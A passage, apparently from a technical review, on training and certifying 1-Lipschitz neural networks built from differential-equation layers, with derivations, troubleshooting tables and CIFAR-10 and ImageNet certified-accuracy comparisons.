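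For certification, one can avoid this problem by building a separate fixed-width network for each class. Every score is then 1-Lipschitz, which is all the certificate m/2 requires. If these networks approximate the distance scores described earlier to within η, the margin at every member of a class is at least 2r − 2η, and the certified radius is at least r − η. The architecture can thus come arbitrarily close to the best possible certificate for separated classes on a bounded set. It remains open whether a fixed-width network of this kind can approximate every vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function while keeping the joint bound at 1.

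### Comparison with GroupSort networks

The restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem comes from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018), which uses it to prove universality for networks that alternate linear layers with GroupSort. With groups of two, GroupSort replaces each pair of entries with its maximum and minimum, as the folding layer does. For Euclidean distances between inputs, the universality theorem limits each row of the first matrix to a length of at most 1. In later matrices, the absolute values in each row must sum to at most 1.

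These conditions make every hidden entry a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. The same is true in the fixed-width residual network, where the main difference is that d of the entries are treated as one block. Both theorems therefore bound parts of the hidden state separately, whereas most practical designs use spectral norms to bound its Euclidean length. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral-norm constraints are universal, and Murari and colleagues similarly left open the case of a unit-norm lifting matrix.

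Plain ReLU layers are less expressive. Anil and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks cannot approximate even |x| if all their matrices have absolute row sums of at most 1. If the spectral norms are at most 1 instead, the obvious construction adds σ(x)/√2 and σ(−x)/√2 with weights 1/√2, which gives only |x|/2. The residual layer x − 2σ(x) equals −|x| exactly, so the residual design does not need a sorting activation.

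### Depth, size and training

Ordinary two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set if they are wide enough. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that no such proof existed for Lipschitz networks of any fixed depth. The theorems of Murari and colleagues also let the depth grow. Their construction for the maximum of n entries uses n − 1 layers, more than necessary. The rows of W that compare separate pairs are perpendicular, so one layer can compare n/2 pairs at once, and the maximum of 1,024 entries takes 10 layers instead of 1,023. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) cites a similar logarithmic bound for unconstrained ReLU networks, which can represent any piecewise linear function of d variables with depth at most log₂(d + 1), rounded up.

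Neither theorem of Murari and colleagues gives a rate, meaning a network size sufficient for a given accuracy. In high dimensions, that size has to be enormous for the least regular functions. A grid with spacing 0.2 in the ten-dimensional unit cube has 6¹⁰ points, or about 60 million. A 1-Lipschitz function can take the value 0.1 or −0.1 at each grid point in any pattern, because neighbouring values differ by at most 0.2. An approximation with an error below 0.1 must get every sign right, so the architecture must be able to produce every pattern of 60 million signs. The same requirement applies to unconstrained networks, so the Lipschitz bound does not cause it. Useful functions on images must be much more regular than the worst case.

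The proofs set the weights explicitly from a known list of affine pieces. Training instead learns all the weights from examples by gradient descent, and the theory does not guarantee that it finds the folds used in the construction.

The proofs also rely on an activation that scales with its input and can form exact maxima, and tanh does neither. Multiplying W and b by c in a tanh layer makes its bend c times sharper but also c times smaller, so the layer cannot approach a sharp fold of fixed size. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues obtained 76.8% accuracy with ReLU, 56.6% with tanh and 52.4% with the sigmoid. The sigmoid may have been at a further disadvantage because the step size in their formula is only a quarter of its largest safe step.

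### Why exact flows need extra dimensions

Solutions of the differential equation that start at different points never meet, so a network that follows the equation closely cannot map two inputs to the same output. In one dimension, solutions also cannot overtake each other, so the flow is an increasing function. No increasing or decreasing function approximates |x| between −1 and 1 with a maximum error below ½, which is the error of the constant function ½. In two dimensions, a flow followed by a linear score cannot be positive on a disc and negative on a ring around it. The region with positive scores is a continuously deformed half-plane, so it extends to infinity and would have to cross the ring.

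Exact descent also cannot rotate without shrinking area. Suppose a flow down quadratic convex potentials, which may change with time, preserves 99% of the area of the unit disc. If H(t) is the matrix of second derivatives and tr H is the sum of its eigenvalues, the area shrinks by the factor exp(−∫ tr H dt), so the integral is about 0.01. Each point's speed is at most the largest eigenvalue, which is at most tr H, so no point travels farther than about 0.01. But two layers that take full-size explicit steps can produce a quarter-turn with no loss of area.

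With an extra coordinate, even a non-expansive flow can approximately fold its input. Suppose the input x starts at the point (x, 0) in the plane, below a V-shaped line whose arms rise at an angle θ. Half the squared distance to the region above the V is a convex potential, and its flow moves every point straight towards the nearest point of that region. After a long time, the input line has bent into the V, and each arm has shrunk by the factor cos θ. The height is then sin θ·cos θ·|x|, which is at most |x|/2. Bending the line gradually shrinks the arms much less. With 50 successive regions, each with arms 1.7° steeper than the last, the arms reach 85° and keep about 98% of their length. The height is then about 0.97·|x|, while x and −x remain about 9% of their original distance apart. The zero-filled channels that widen a convex potential network provide such extra coordinates.

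Flows can approximate functions outside the 1-Lipschitz class when they are combined with unconstrained linear layers. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) studies networks of the form A₂φ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the flow of du/dt = σ(Au + b) and has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^δ for a chosen number δ. According to Murari and colleagues, these networks can still approximate every continuous function if the outer matrices A₁ and A₂ are unconstrained. The whole network's constant is at most ‖A₂‖₂·e^δ·‖A₁‖₂, so the outer matrices can make the network sensitive to its input even though the flow's constant is limited. If the norms of these matrices are also bounded, the networks can no longer approximate every continuous function. De Marinis and colleagues give the example of approximating 10x with a network whose constant is at most 5. On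 the interval from −1 to 1, the smallest possible error is then 5.

*Autonomous-Flow-Based Generation* (2025) gives a more quantitative result for a narrower set of targets, invertible maps that are compositions of flows. A composition of ReLU neural ODEs can approximate such a map with a Lipschitz bound that does not grow as the accuracy improves. However, the bound is a product with one factor e^L per vector field, where L is that field's Lipschitz constant, so it generally exceeds 1. The network also grows quickly with the dimension d. The construction allows each vector field about 16d²(n + 1)^d weights, where a larger n gives a better approximation. For d = 10 and n = 9, this is 16 trillion weights.

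## Training the network and recognising when it goes wrong

These networks are trained mostly like any other, except that each layer's step size must stay within the safe limit as the weights change.

### The training loop

Ehrhardt and colleagues published code that does this in five stages:

1. Before training, run many rounds of power iteration on each weight matrix and store the resulting vector.
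2. Pass a small batch of examples through the network and compute the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss and update the weights.
4. Refresh each norm estimate with one round of power iteration, starting from the stored vector.
5. Adjust the step sizes to the new estimates and return to stage 2.

The largest-step layer of Meunier and colleagues combines stages 4 and 5 with the forward pass and sets the step to 2/‖W‖₂². Ehrhardt and colleagues, like Sherry and colleagues, instead keep each block's total time T fixed and add steps when the step-size limit requires it. The number of steps is T·‖W‖₂²/2, rounded up. For T = 1, a norm of 1.4 needs one step, a norm of 2 needs two and a norm of 10 needs 50. Large weights therefore slow the network, and a mild penalty on their size (weight decay) keeps the number of steps down.

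Rounding up also makes the layer change abruptly. For a single ReLU unit with T = 1 and a weight norm just below √2, one full step multiplies the active direction by almost −1. Once the norm passes √2, the block takes two half-steps, and the first reduces that direction almost to zero. A tiny weight update can therefore make the loss jump. The step 2/‖W‖₂² avoids this problem because it varies continuously with the weights.

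After one round of power iteration, the norm estimate can still be slightly too low. If it is 1% too low, the largest step stretches the strongest direction by up to 4%, which could compound to a factor of about 50 over 100 layers.

The constraint slows training less when batches are large, because the program processes the weights once per update regardless of batch size. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, measured this for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Their Lipschitz network took 2.36 times as long per update as an unconstrained one with batches of 30 images, and 1.09 times as long with batches of 100.

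### Why gradients can still vanish

The backpropagated gradient passes through the Jacobians of all later layers before reaching an early one, so in a 1-Lipschitz network it can vanish but not explode. Checking the layers one at a time can miss a vanishing gradient. For example, the matrices diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) both have norm 1, but their product shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length. Convex potential layers are prone to the same problem because each one preserves some directions and shrinks others, and the preserved directions differ between layers. Comparing the gradient's length at the last layer with its length at the first is a better check.

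A calculation with random weights shows how fast the loss can be. Suppose W is a large square matrix of independent random entries with variance 1/d, where d is the number of columns, and half the ReLU units are active. Then ‖W‖₂² is about 4, and the largest safe step is h = 1/2. With M = WᵀDW, where D selects the active units, the layer's Jacobian is I − hM. For a random unit vector v, the average of ⟨v, Mv⟩ is 1/2 and the average of ‖Mv‖² is 3/4, so

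average ‖v − hMv‖² = 1 − 2h·(1/2) + h²·(3/4) = 0.6875.

Each layer thus reduces the gradient to about 83% of its length. Ten layers leave 15%, and 100 layers leave less than a hundred-millionth.

Smaller steps slow the gradient's decay per layer. At a tenth of the largest step, 8.5% of the gradient remains after 100 layers. Those layers cover only as much time as ten of the largest steps, after which 15% remains. Smaller steps therefore allow more layers for the same loss of gradient, but not more total transformation.

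A better remedy is to start from a matrix W with orthonormal rows. The largest step is then 2, and the Jacobian I − 2WᵀDW reflects the directions of the active units and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradients therefore keep their length at any depth. Training can later make the rows no longer orthonormal, so this property is guaranteed only at initialisation.

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of gradients throughout training, but an unsuitable activation function can still shrink them. ReLU blocks the gradient at inactive units. If half the units are inactive at each layer, the squared length halves on average, so after 100 layers the gradient has about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original length. GroupSort preserves the length because it only rearranges the gradient's entries, and the Householder activation preserves it too. Meunier and colleagues point out that dividing an ordinary weight matrix by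 its spectral norm does not preserve gradient length, because the matrix's other singular values can become very small.

When gradients vanish, the loss barely moves and the early weights hardly change. If the loss is still high and the gradient shrinks sharply from the last layer to the first, the network has a vanishing-gradient problem. Small gradients alone do not prove this, since they also occur when training has succeeded.

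### Hamiltonian networks and the conflict with a Lipschitz bound

Hamiltonian networks address vanishing gradients by imposing a lower bound on the Jacobian norm. Ehrhardt and colleagues split the state into two halves, q and p, and update them in turn:

q′ = q + hBᵀσ(Bp + b), then p′ = p − hCᵀσ(Cq′ + c).

This is a symplectic Euler step. Its Jacobian M satisfies

MᵀΩM = Ω, with Ω = [[0, I], [−I, 0]],

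which is the definition of a symplectic matrix. Since Ω has norm 1, taking norms on both sides gives 1 ≤ ‖M‖₂². The product of symplectic matrices is symplectic, so the lower bound holds for the whole stack of layers.

This bound concerns only the direction that the stack stretches most. Rearranging the definition gives M⁻¹ = Ω⁻¹MᵀΩ. Because Ω is orthogonal, M⁻¹ has the same singular values as M. The singular values of an inverse are also the reciprocals of the original ones, so those of M come in pairs s and 1/s. For example, the update q′ = q + p, with p unchanged, stretches one direction by 1.618 and shrinks another to 0.618. A gradient that points in a shrinking direction can still fade. Ehrhardt and colleagues write that the construction removes the vanishing gradient problem, but the bound does not rule out this case.

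The pairing also shows why the design conflicts with a Lipschitz bound of 1. If no singular value exceeds 1, none can lie below 1 either, so M must be orthogonal. A smooth layer whose Jacobian is orthogonal at every point preserves all distances, so it must be an affine map Qx + c, with Q a constant orthogonal matrix.

Building the layer from ReLU units does not avoid this. Two linear pieces that meet along a plane must agree on it, so if both preserve distances, they are either identical or differ by a reflection. A reflection has determinant −1 and symplectic matrices have determinant 1, so in a symplectic layer the pieces must be identical. This rules out the folds that make the convex potential layer expressive, so a nonlinear layer must give up either the symplectic structure or the bound of 1.

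For Hamiltonian layers with a non-decreasing activation function, the lower bound still holds under explicit Euler steps, although Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that these steps are not symplectic and might lose it. The Jacobian is I + hΩS, where S is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. As in the antisymmetric layer, the eigenvalues of ΩS are either zero or imaginary pairs ±iω, so the determinant of I + hΩS is a product of factors 1 + h²ω² and is at least 1. The determinant of the whole stack's Jacobian is then also at least 1, so its singular values cannot all be below 1.

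Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021), in *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks*, used explicit Euler steps in a 64-layer network that separated two classes of points in the plane. Over 960 training iterations, the norms of the Jacobians from several layers to the last one stayed between 1 and 17, or between 1 and 37 when all layers shared the same weights. In a fully connected 32-layer network without skip connections, the gradients soon vanished, and training stopped after about 200 iterations at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A norm of 17 is good for training but bad for robustness, because some small change at an earlier layer becomes 17 times larger by the last layer. The norms were measured only at the points tested, so they do not give an upper bound for all inputs.

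Ehrhardt and colleagues (2025) trained four networks to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, a standard test known as the Swiss roll. A Hamiltonian network and an ordinary residual network, both with 12 layers, classified every test point correctly. A plain network without skip connections reached 79% accuracy with two layers but only 51% with 12, where its Jacobian norms collapsed. Adding layers can therefore make a plain network fail, and ordinary skip connections are enough to prevent this on an easy problem. The comparison doesn't show an advantage for the Hamiltonian network over the residual one, and it included no 1-Lipschitz network.

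### A thousand layers and a fixed step

In 2022, Meunier and colleagues tested whether convex potential networks remain trainable at great depth by training networks of 100 to 1,000 convolutional layers, with 30 channels each, to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. They did not use batch normalisation, gradient clipping (which limits the size of gradients) or dropout (which switches off random units during training). All the networks learned, although the deepest ones took a few epochs (passes through the training data) to begin improving. The extra depth did not improve accuracy. Another group had already trained a 10,000-layer network without skip connections in 2018, and depth did not improve accuracy there either.

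In the random-weight calculation, 1,000 full-size steps would multiply the gradient by about 10⁻⁸¹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The steps would shrink differences between inputs by the same factor, so such a network could not tell images apart. The layers that Meunier and colleagues trained must therefore have preserved differences much better than independent random matrices would.

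Their main networks were shallower, but size still affected training time considerably. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 22 seconds for the smallest model and 163 seconds for the largest, or about 73 minutes and nine hours over the full 200 epochs. The largest model reached 78.5% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 75.6% for the smallest. Reducing the batch size from 256 images to 64 raised the smallest model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, but each epoch took about twice as long.

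In another experiment, they kept the step size constant and no longer adjusted it to the norm of W:

| Fixed step size | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.2% | 63.0% |
| 0.01 | 78.5% | 61.0% |

The attack searched for harmful perturbations of length up to 36/255, about 0.14. At a step of 1.0, the network classified more unperturbed images correctly than any constrained model. However, it lost its certificate because nothing kept the weights within the safe range, and it did not gain robustness. The constrained models provably classify 62% to 64% of images correctly at the same radius, and an attack can only give an optimistic estimate of robustness.

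Meunier and colleagues regarded the Lipschitz constants of the relaxed networks as unknown, but one can bound them after training. A layer with step h has a Lipschitz constant of at most max(1, h‖W‖₂² − 1). At h = 0.01, a layer is 1-Lipschitz as long as ‖W‖₂ is below about 14, so the network with the smallest step might still have a useful certificate. At larger steps, the bound can quickly become useless. If h‖W‖₂² is 3 in each of 20 layers, the bound is 2 for each layer and about a million for the whole network.

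### Why the loss matters more than usual

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss. For two classes and a lead m of the correct score over the other, it equals

log(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead over the other scores grows, so an unconstrained network that classifies every example correctly can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its scores. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so the leads of two examples from different classes a distance D apart add up to at most √2·D. This bound keeps the loss from getting arbitrarily close to zero.

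Suppose there are ten classes, examples of different classes are at distance 1, and the correct class always scores 0.71 higher than each of the others. The network then classifies every example correctly, but its cross-entropy is 1.69. Giving every class the same score yields 2.30, so someone used to ordinary networks might conclude that training had failed.

The limited lead also changes which examples training concentrates on. In the two-class case, an example's influence on the update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its lead. A correctly classified example with a lead of 0.71 still has about half the influence of a misclassified one that trails by 0.71. Training may therefore leave a difficult example on the wrong side of the boundary to widen the leads of several easy ones.

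A temperature τ changes this balance by multiplying the scores inside the loss, so the two-class loss becomes log(1 + e^(−τm)). Many texts divide by the temperature instead, which reverses the meaning of "high" and "low". At τ = 20, a correct example with a lead of 0.71 has about a millionth of the influence of one that trails by the same amount. Training then concentrates on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, which favours accuracy. When τ is small, the loss is close to log 2 − τm/2, so training maximises the average lead even if this causes some mistakes. An unconstrained network can compensate for any choice of τ by rescaling the weights of its last layer, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so τ largely determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Pay attention to your loss*.

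Massena and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that this also holds for labelling every pixel in an image. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a Lipschitz network trained at a high temperature labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for an unconstrained network of the same design. The gap was much wider on a measure that gives small classes, such as pedestrians, the same weight as large ones, where the Lipschitz network scored 51.8 out of 100 and the unconstrained one 64.6. The Lipschitz network's leads were also too small for useful certificates, so they set τ to 20 for the certified network, which provably labels 81.8% of pixels correctly under perturbations of length 0.1. For pet photographs and medical images they used τ = 5. No single value suits every dataset, because the attainable leads depend on the distances between the classes.

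A margin loss controls the same trade-off more directly. The loss on each example is the amount by which the correct class's lead over the next-highest score falls short of a target, and it is zero once the lead reaches the target. Meunier and colleagues set the target to 0.7, which corresponds to a certified radius of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49 in the units of the network's input. When they varied the target, larger values lowered accuracy on unperturbed images but preserved more accuracy under large perturbations.

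The Lipschitz bound can also keep the training loss high in regression. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained three networks to undo the distortion of the two-number measuring device, with Lipschitz bounds in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9. Each looser bound gave a lower training loss. Retraining with a looser bound is therefore a useful test. If the loss levels off at a lower value while the gradients are healthy, the constraint was keeping it high.

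### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy stays near the value for guessing, and gradients are far smaller at the first layer than at the last | Vanishing gradients | Start from orthonormal rows, remove layers, or use orthogonal layers with GroupSort |
| The loss levels off well above zero, but training accuracy is good | The bound limits the scores | Judge progress by accuracy and margins; raise τ if accuracy matters more |
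| The loss jumps and each update suddenly takes longer | A larger norm has added a substep | Add weight decay, shorten the total time, or use a continuously varying step |
| Gradients grow on the way back through the layers | A norm estimate is too low, or a layer such as batch normalisation breaks the bound | Run more power iterations and check the layers one by one |
| Accuracy changes when the program switches from training to evaluation | The norm estimates had not converged, so the step sizes change | Run power iteration to convergence before each evaluation |
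| Accuracy is high, but certified radii are close to zero | τ is too high or the target margin too small | Lower τ or raise the target |
| Correct examples have wide margins, but many training examples are wrong | τ is too low or the target margin too large | Raise τ or lower the target |

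## Checking the bound and judging the results

A network has a certificate only if the bound holds for the weights and step sizes it uses after training. Most of the check concerns the weights, so that part needs to run only once per network.

### From the weights to a certified radius

1. Run power iteration on every weight matrix until it converges, compute the step sizes from the results, and freeze both.
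2. Bound each layer. A convex potential layer with ReLU and step size h has a bound of max(1, h‖W‖₂² − 1), which is 1 if the step is safe.
3. Multiply the bounds of all layers, including the last one and any scaling of the input. The product is K.
4. Run the network on the input and subtract the second-highest score from the highest. This is the margin m.
5. Compute the certified radius m/(√2·K).

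Consider a network for photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1. Before the first layer, the program divides the three colour channels by 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26, which stretches distances by at most 1/0.24, or 4.17. The network then has thirty convex potential layers, each with a bound of 1, and a linear last layer with spectral norm 1.2. The bound for the whole network is therefore K = 4.17 · 1 · 1.2 = 5.0. For one image, the scores of the three classes are 6.1, 4.0 and 3.3. The margin is 6.1 − 4.0 = 2.1, so the certified radius is 2.1/(√2 · 5.0), or 0.297.

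Researchers usually report certified accuracy at the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), where 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. If the prediction is correct, this image counts toward certified accuracy at the first two radii. Leaving out the input scaling would give K = 1.2 and a radius of 1.24, more than four times the correct value.

The tighter certificate for a linear last layer divides the lead over each class i by 4.17·‖w_y − wᵢ‖. Suppose the distance ‖w_y − wᵢ‖ is 1.1 for the second class and 1.5 for the third. The leads of 2.1 and 2.8 then give radii of 0.458 and 0.448. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, so the image now passes at 108/255 as well. The program has to check every class because the class with the lowest score can limit the radius, as it does here.

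Even a large margin does not certify robustness without a bound K on the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network around a CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. For the same photograph, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

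### How a bound fails without warning

If power iteration stops too early, it underestimates the norms and the steps become too long. If the estimates are 1% too low, the example's 30 layers together could stretch distances by a factor of 3.3, so the proof would cover a radius of only 0.09 instead of 0.297. The accuracy, loss and margins would still look normal despite this error.

Meunier and colleagues consider 100 rounds sufficient because the error shrinks geometrically. The rate depends on the gap between the largest singular values. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 1,000 of 0.99, and the starting vector has equal components in all these directions. After 100 rounds the estimate is 0.990, still 1% too low, but it barely changes from one round to the next, so a program could easily return it as the final value. After 300 rounds the error is below 0.01%. Convolutions on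 large images are prone to this problem because a filter has almost the same effect on neighbouring frequencies, which produces many nearly equal singular values.

An upper bound removes the risk. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which multiplies matrices together instead of multiplying a vector by a matrix. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The method computes WᵀW, squares the result repeatedly, and takes the corresponding root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm. For diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2, the bound is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one product and 2.001 after two. For the matrix with 1,000 nearly equal singular values, ten products leave an error far below 0.001%. Each product takes more computation than a round of power iteration, but the final check runs only once.

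Rounding is another source of error, because the proofs treat weights and scores as exact real numbers. Standard 32-bit arithmetic changes each result by at most 0.000006%, which rarely matters unless an image lies at the edge of a radius. Lower precision can matter more. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train their *LipNeXt* networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can change each number by up to 0.4%. A typical LipNeXt network has 32 blocks, each multiplying by three orthogonal matrices. If rounding raised the norm of every matrix by 0.1%, the 96 matrices together could stretch distances by 10%. To be safe, one can recompute the norms of the stored matrices in high precision, include any excess in K, and subtract an allowance for rounding from the margin.

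Programming errors can do more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a certification program with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and while doing so found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an earlier method called GloRo. In one demonstration that Brau and colleagues cite, a model had certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Attacking certified images is therefore a useful way to find errors, since a single success inside a certified radius proves that something is wrong, but it can't show that the certificates are correct.

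### When the bound is far too high

If K is larger than the true Lipschitz constant, the certificates are still valid, but the certified radii are smaller than they could be. For example, if the product rule gives K = 1 and the true constant is 0.5, every certified radius is half of what it could be. Computing the true constant of a trained network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all networks. The largest singular value of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs gives a lower bound. If this is close to K, the product rule's bound is nearly tight. If it is much smaller, either the product rule's bound is loose or the sample has missed the points where the network is steepest.

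Meunier and colleagues suspected this fault in their own networks after attacking them. Under attacks with perturbations of length 0.8 on CIFAR-10, their smallest network was more than ten percentage points more accurate than a network of ten orthogonal layers, although the two networks' certified accuracies differed by less than three points. A true Lipschitz constant below 1 would explain the difference. But the attack used only ten iterations, so their network may be less robust than it appeared. Hu and colleagues also report that convex potential layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, which would make the bound tighter.

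### Certified accuracy in 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the largest convex potential network of Meunier and colleagues classified 78.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certified 64.4% at radius 36/255. Its main competitor was SOC-20, a network with 20 of Singla and Feizi's skew-orthogonal convolutions, which reached 78.0% and 62.7%. On CIFAR-100, SOC-20 did better, reaching 48.3% and 34.4%, compared with 47.8% and 33.4% for the convex potential network.

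These differences are small. A test set of 10,000 images has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and the convex potential network had almost nine times as many weights. An improved SOC-20, with the Householder activation and a training term that rewards large certificates, certified 36.0% of the CIFAR-10 images at radius 108/255, compared with 33.0% for the convex potential network. (Hu and colleagues print the figures of this improved version under the plain name SOC-20.)

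Two newer designs have since raised the figures. BRONet (2025) uses matrices of the form I − 2P, where P projects onto a learned subspace. Multiplying by such a matrix is the largest safe Euler step down the quadratic potential ½‖Px‖². LipNeXt combines orthogonal matrices and pixel shifts with an activation function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Since

|x| = x + 2·max(0, −x),

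this activation is the largest safe step down the convex potential ½·max(0, −x)². A LipNeXt block thus has the same two ingredients as the split layer for the field −∇f(x) + Ax, a linear map that preserves distances and a step down a convex potential. The potential is fixed, and training adjusts the linear maps and offsets.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for networks trained without additional images.

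| Network | Layer as a time step | Weights | Accuracy, unperturbed | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Midpoint step for a skew-symmetric field | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC-20 | Exact flow of a skew-symmetric field | 27 million | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Convex potential | Euler step down a learned potential | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
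| Almost-orthogonal | None | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | Euler step down a quadratic potential | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | Distance-preserving map, then Euler step | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | Distance-preserving map, then Euler step | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Which network performs best depends on the radius. The almost-orthogonal network has the lowest accuracy on unperturbed images but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, because its loss function favours large margins. The networks also differ in size and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the layer.

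Hu and colleagues also reprint results that come closer to doing so, covering seven layer types in networks of 59 to 83 million weights, trained with additional images from a generative model. At 36/255, all seven certify between 76.4% and 78.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The rescaled convex potential layer reaches 76.8%, the Cayley layer 77.7%, the skew-orthogonal convolution 78.2% and the BRONet layer 78.3%. The original convex potential layer is not among the seven. The choice of layer changes the figure by at most two points in these results, while the generated images raise the BRONet figure by almost eight. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so further gains require ever more data.

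LipNeXt also needed additional training images. Without them, the larger network certified fewer images at 108/255 than the smaller one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images, a network with 512 million weights correctly classified 92.7% of unperturbed images and certified 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii, the highest certified accuracies they report on CIFAR-10.

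ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs, remains much harder. A LipNeXt network with two billion weights classifies 57.0% of the images correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points over earlier work, but only among networks trained without generated images, where BRONet certified 37.6%. When trained with generated images, BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million weights, half a point below a LipNeXt network more than 20 times as large. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. In tests on 400 of the classes, doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 26.2% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 blocks raised it only to 26.8%.

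The main alternative to all these designs is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Averaging over noise removes abrupt changes in the output. Brau and colleagues recall that, for noise with standard deviation s, a fixed transformation of the vote shares has a Lipschitz constant of 1/s for any network. But a program can only estimate the shares from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. Hu and colleagues say smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, while a Lipschitz network needs one.

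### Speed and memory

The smallest convex potential network took 22 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with 31 for the Cayley network and 52 for SOC-20. It was also slightly more accurate than the Cayley network at every radius. The largest convex potential network led in accuracy but took about three times as long to train as SOC-20.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), by Prach, Brau and colleagues, systematically compares memory use, speed and certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite it as evidence that the residual term in the convex potential layer and its rescaled version improves performance. They decline to name a best layer because the choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the target radius.

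After training, a convex potential layer needs only its stored weights and step size, so its main computation is two convolutions. A layer that works on frequencies, such as the Cayley layer, still needs two Fourier transforms for every input. BRONet needs these transforms too, and it also needs complex numbers at a precision that, according to Hu and colleagues, takes about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

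LipNeXt avoids both convolutions and Fourier transforms. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so that it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The theorem needs one more condition, because the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances on a row of three pixels that wraps around. For a k × k filter, an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high is enough, and images in practice are that large.

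To keep a matrix X orthogonal during training, LipNeXt replaces it with X·e^Δ at each update, where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix. The weights thus follow the flow of a skew-symmetric field, which skew-orthogonal convolutions apply to the data from layer to layer. Because Δ is small, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. LipNeXt keeps three for the smallest updates, so a rotation by an angle θ also stretches vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). Under the size limit that Hu and colleagues set for these updates, the stretch is at most 0.00002% per update. After each pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix, so the errors do not build up from pass to pass.

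On eight graphics processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with one billion weights and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has 86 million.

### Stability without a computed bound

Many networks based on differential equations come with a stability theorem but no value for K, and researchers then judge their robustness by attacking them. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading this can be. Its neural ODEs were made of damped skew-symmetric blocks similar to Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric layer. After ordinary training, they appeared to withstand attacks about as well as networks trained specifically to resist them.

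Huang and colleagues concluded that the robustness came mainly from misleading gradients. Many attacks use the network's gradient to choose a perturbation. The numerical solver, which adapted its step sizes to each input, distorted this gradient, so the attacks searched in poor directions and missed harmful perturbations. Attacks that depended less on the gradient did not have this problem.

The paper's stability theorem guarantees that for every tolerated change in the output, there is some radius within which the input may vary. It does not give the radius, which could be far smaller than one step in pixel brightness. The proof also relies on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which do not bound the distance between two solutions. A robustness certificate based on a computed Lipschitz bound K does not rely on an attack, so misleading gradients cannot inflate it.

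### A convergence proof for image reconstruction

A Lipschitz bound can also guarantee that an algorithm converges. Suppose a camera records y = Bx + noise, where B blurs the original image x. One family of methods, called plug-and-play, alternates between fitting the measurement and removing noise:

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ − τ∇E(xₖ)), with E(x) = ‖Bx − y‖².

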